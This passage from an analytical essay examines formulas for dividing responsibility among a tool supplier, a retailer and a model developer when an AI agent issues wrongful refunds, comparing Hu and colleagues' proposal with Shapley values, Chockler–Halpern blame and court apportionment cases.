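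Removing data can also remove the field that decides a dispute. If the retailer kept only a hash of the lookup tool's report, it could verify a copy that someone else had kept. Without such a copy, it might not be able to prove what the report contained. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data protection law but don't develop a way to resolve it.

The conflict is worse because a claimant in England generally has six years to sue for negligence. The retailer could keep amounts, tool reports, versions and policy decisions for that long and delete customers' names and messages much sooner. It would lose some evidence of what individual customers had complained about, but that would matter little for these 400 refunds because the false reports came from the tool.

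## A formula for dividing responsibility

A court that finds several companies careless still has to decide how much of the loss each one should bear. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for calculating the shares, based on how much each party's decisions raised the chance of the harm and whether that party could have foreseen it.

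### The definitions

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| p | A party | The supplier of the lookup tool |
| ω | A harm | Losing more than $10,000 to wrongful refunds in one night |
| τ | The run, meaning the sequence of the agent's actions and their effects | The night of the 400 refunds |
| τ₋ₚ | The same run with p's relevant decisions neutralised | The same night with an accurate tool |
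| κ | p's causal contribution | How much the faulty tool raised the chance of the loss |
| C | The harms p could reasonably have foreseen beforehand | Whether the supplier should have expected false reports to trigger refunds |
| ρ | p's share of the responsibility, from 0 to 1 | The supplier's share |
| ρ_inst | The share left to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies | Whatever the parties don't carry |

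The causal contribution is the probability of the harm as things happened, minus its probability without p's decisions:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Neutralising a party's decisions leaves its role in place, so the agent still has a lookup tool, but one that works. Since the run has already happened, the probabilities make most sense as frequencies across many replays of it.

The shares must then meet three conditions:

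1. **Proportionality:** ρ is proportional to κ if the harm is in C, and zero otherwise.
2. **Completeness:** the parties' shares and ρ_inst add up to 1.
3. **Non-evasion:** a party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen has a share above zero.

### The refunds in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that experts replay the retailer's night and the harm occurs 90% of the time. Correcting one party's decisions at a time gives these results:

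| Party | Correction | Probability of harm | κ | Share | Share if the developer couldn't foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool supplier | Accurate tool | 0.05 | 0.85 | 44% | 52% |
| Retailer, as policy author | Daily cap on refunds | 0.10 | 0.80 | 41% | 48% |
| Model's developer | More careful model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 15% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 1.95. If institutions bear no responsibility, each party's share is its contribution divided by 1.95. The supplier would then bear about $85,400 of the $196,000 loss, the retailer $80,400 and the developer $30,200. If the developer couldn't have foreseen the harm, the other two would split its $30,200.

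### What can change the shares

The developer's 15% share depends on how careful the imaginary replacement model is, which Hu and colleagues don't specify. If the replacement always stopped to ask after 20 defect reports, the probability of harm might fall to 0.05. The developer's contribution would then be 0.85 and its share 34%, although the real model hadn't changed. Choosing the replacement means deciding what a reasonable developer would have built, which is much the same question a court has to answer in a negligence claim.

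The contributions also add up to more than the 0.90 probability of harm, because an accurate tool and a daily cap would each have prevented most of the same loss. This overlap makes the shares depend on how many parties one counts. Suppose the operations manager and the head of finance count separately, and either could have insisted on a cap. Each then has a contribution of 0.80, so the total rises to 2.75. The supplier's share falls from 44% to 31%, and the retailer's two employees together have 58%. A court would normally treat the retailer as one party, but the formula doesn't require this.

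Overlap can also reduce responsibility to zero. Suppose the agent consulted two lookup tools that both malfunctioned, and a false report from either was enough to trigger a refund. Correcting only one tool would leave the probability of harm at 0.90, so each supplier's contribution would be zero. The non-evasion condition doesn't help, because it applies only to parties with a contribution above zero. Under the test that Porter and colleagues use, both tools would be causes.

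Even if everyone agrees on the contributions, the three conditions don't determine the shares. Hu and colleagues define ρ_inst by subtraction, so the total is always 1 and the completeness condition doesn't make the proportionality condition precise, contrary to what they say. One could halve every party's share, leave 50% to institutions and still meet all three conditions. Likewise, if the developer couldn't foresee the harm, its 15% could go to institutions instead of to the other two parties. Hu and colleagues would hold an institution responsible for the remainder if it could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or compensation, but didn't. The retailer might struggle to find such an institution.

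Foreseeability is a legal judgement that must be made before the calculation can start, and Hu and colleagues accept that people must make it. They use an objective standard, so a party can't escape responsibility by staying ignorant. But the formula allows only yes or no, so a supplier that ignored 30 complaints about false reports gets the same answer as one that merely should have known its tool might fail.

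People don't always put the most blame on whoever could best foresee the harm, either. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and both its developer and an inattentive user had contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the user more, although they thought the developer was better able to foresee it.

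### The responsibility tensor

Hu and colleagues also want to record different kinds of responsibility. They discuss eight "dimensions": law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. The responsibility tensor, R, is a three-way table in which the entry R[p, ω, d] gives party p's responsibility for harm ω in dimension d. Each dimension has a weight, w, and the weights add up to 1. A party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries:

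ρ(p, ω) = w₁R[p, ω, d₁] + w₂R[p, ω, d₂] + …

Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Party | Standards | Practice | Share with equal weights | Share with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool supplier | 0.60 | 0.28 | 44% | 52% |
| Retailer | 0.22 | 0.60 | 41% | 31.5% |
| Model's developer | 0.18 | 0.12 | 15% | 16.5% |

Giving more weight to standards moves 8 percentage points of responsibility onto the supplier, even though its causal contribution is still 0.85. But the proportionality condition was supposed to keep the shares proportional to the causal contributions. Either someone must adjust the entries to cancel out the new weights, in which case the weights have no effect, or the shares are no longer proportional.

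Hu and colleagues anticipate the objection that people with different values will never agree on the weights. They reply that writing the weights down makes the disagreement visible, so people can challenge the weights. This reply has some merit, since a published weight is easier to dispute than an unexplained verdict. But they want the parties to set the weights before deployment, and a supplier that already caps its liability in its standard terms could also use those terms to set weights in its own favour.

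They also answer the objection that detailed records would be expensive and slow down useful products. They argue that the real obstacle for agents is lack of trust, which better records would reduce. Their own evidence for this is mixed. They cite a PwC survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents, and a Deloitte report that agents are spreading faster than the safeguards on them. Both suggest that companies aren't waiting for better records. The paper's legal argument also refers to the presumption of fault in the AI Liability Directive, which the EU had withdrawn seven months earlier.

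### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues describe κ as "a theoretical anchor" that can't be observed directly, and they suggest estimating it from logs, replays and controlled tests. In their preliminary experiments, they instead trained monitors that read an agent's run as it happens and estimate whether it is about to fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than both chance and a language model without special training. A company could use such a monitor to stop an agent before it does damage.

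The training data contained no information about who caused a failure. An automatic checker marked each run as a success or a failure, and the monitors learned to recognise the last few steps of failing runs.

One of the benchmarks, WebArena, gives agents tasks on websites. A version of the monitor sorts unfinished runs into states, each with a risk score. In one state, with a risk of 0.510, the agent has typed a search that doesn't fit the task, such as "CMU". Hu and colleagues attribute this to the developer of the agent's skill, for failing to specify where the agent should look. In another, with a risk of 0.434, the agent has left the site to search Google, which they attribute to the platform operator, for failing to restrict navigation.

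The risk scores don't support either conclusion, because the model may have misread the task or the instructions may have been vague. To test the first explanation, the researchers would have had to give the agent a better-specified skill, rerun the tasks and count how many fewer failed. They could have estimated κ from that comparison, but they don't report one or calculate any shares for the example.

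A warning sign may also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The riskiest state, at 0.857, occurs when the agent clicks something and then returns to the homepage early in the task. Agents may do this because they are already lost, and then preventing it wouldn't make the task succeed. Earlier work on agent logs found that even identifying the step that went wrong is difficult. Identifying the party responsible for that step takes more evidence.

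### Other ways to calculate a share

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles overlapping causes better. It corrects the parties' decisions one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each correction lowers the probability of harm. A party's value is the average reduction from correcting its decision, across all the orders.

Suppose that correcting any two of the three parties in the refund example would remove the risk entirely. The Shapley values are then 0.40 for the supplier, 0.375 for the retailer and 0.125 for the developer. They add up to 0.90, which gives shares of 44%, 42% and 14%, almost the same as before. The difference is much greater for the two faulty tools. Each supplier is assigned the harm when its tool is the second to be corrected, so the two share the responsibility equally instead of both escaping it.

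Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, noticed the same problem in an earlier measure of blame. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so his own choice seems to make no difference, and the earlier measure gives him almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead consider what the fishermen could have done together and divide the group's blame using the Shapley value. They cite a proof that this is the only method that distributes all the blame, ignores the parties' names, and never lowers a party's blame unless that party contributes less to some group.

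Their measure also includes the cost of avoiding the harm, which Hu and colleagues leave out. It multiplies the fall in probability by (N − extra cost)/N, where N determines how much cost matters. If N is $100,000 and a safer model would have cost the developer an extra $60,000, the developer's contribution shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12. The cost of a $100 cap would barely reduce the retailer's contribution. Including cost brings the measure closer to the Hand test, though somebody still has to choose N.

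The choice of method can change how responsibility is divided even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second 40%. There would still have been a 12% chance that neither stopped, so only 0.88 of the risk was avoidable. The Shapley values are 0.64 and 0.24, or 73% and 27% of that total. The formula from Hu and colleagues gives contributions of 0.80 and 0.40, or 67% and 33% of their sum.

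Even with the Shapley value, the supplier's share drops from 44% to 32% if the retailer's manager and finance head count as separate parties. The method also needs a probability for every combination of corrections, which means 8 figures for three parties and 1,024 for ten.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a simpler measure that doesn't divide a fixed total. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. Blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person thought possible, or should have thought possible. If ten marksmen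 fire and only one has a live bullet, but none knows who, each marksman's blame is 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern's measure can miss differences between parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three players in which either the first and third together or the second and third together could be responsible for an outcome. The measure gives each player 1/2, although the third belongs to both pairs. A Shapley calculation based on those pairs gives the third player 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

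### How courts divide damages

Judges divide responsibility without a formula. In *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a car travelling at about 50 mph had hit a 13-year-old girl who stepped out from behind a school minibus. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on her, and the first appeal court reduced this to 70%. The UK Supreme Court awarded her half of the damages, by three votes to two. Lord Reed wrote that no apportionment is "demonstrably correct", partly because a driver's breach of duty and a pedestrian's disregard for her own safety are different kinds of fault.

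The formula would also have produced 50%, but for a different reason. The accident wouldn't have happened if either the girl had waited or the driver had slowed down, so their causal contributions were about equal. By the same reasoning, the formula would give 50% even if the driver had been drunk, whereas the courts considered blameworthiness as well as causation. Still, when three courts give such different answers on the same facts, it would help if judges had to state what they were comparing.

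In the United States, juries often set the percentages. In 2019, a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Florida while its driver was looking for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages, so the percentages determined less than a fifth of the total it owes. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

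The percentages matter most when one party can't pay. Suppose a court accepts the original shares for the refunds. The retailer bears its own 41% and can recover the remaining $115,600, but the tool supplier is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the retailer could collect the whole $115,600 from the model's developer, which could then try to recover the supplier's part. Under the comparative fault rule in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the retailer would get $30,200 from the developer.

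Under joint and several liability, a defendant that wants to pay only its own share may have to prove what that share is, as Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* explains. Replays like those in the refund example could therefore be most useful to a developer trying to show that its model made little difference.

Florida also bars most negligence claimants who are more than 50% at fault from recovering anything. If the retailer counts as one party, its share of fault under the formula is 41%, so it can recover part of its loss. If its manager and finance head count separately and the court adds their shares together, the retailer's share is 58% and it recovers nothing.
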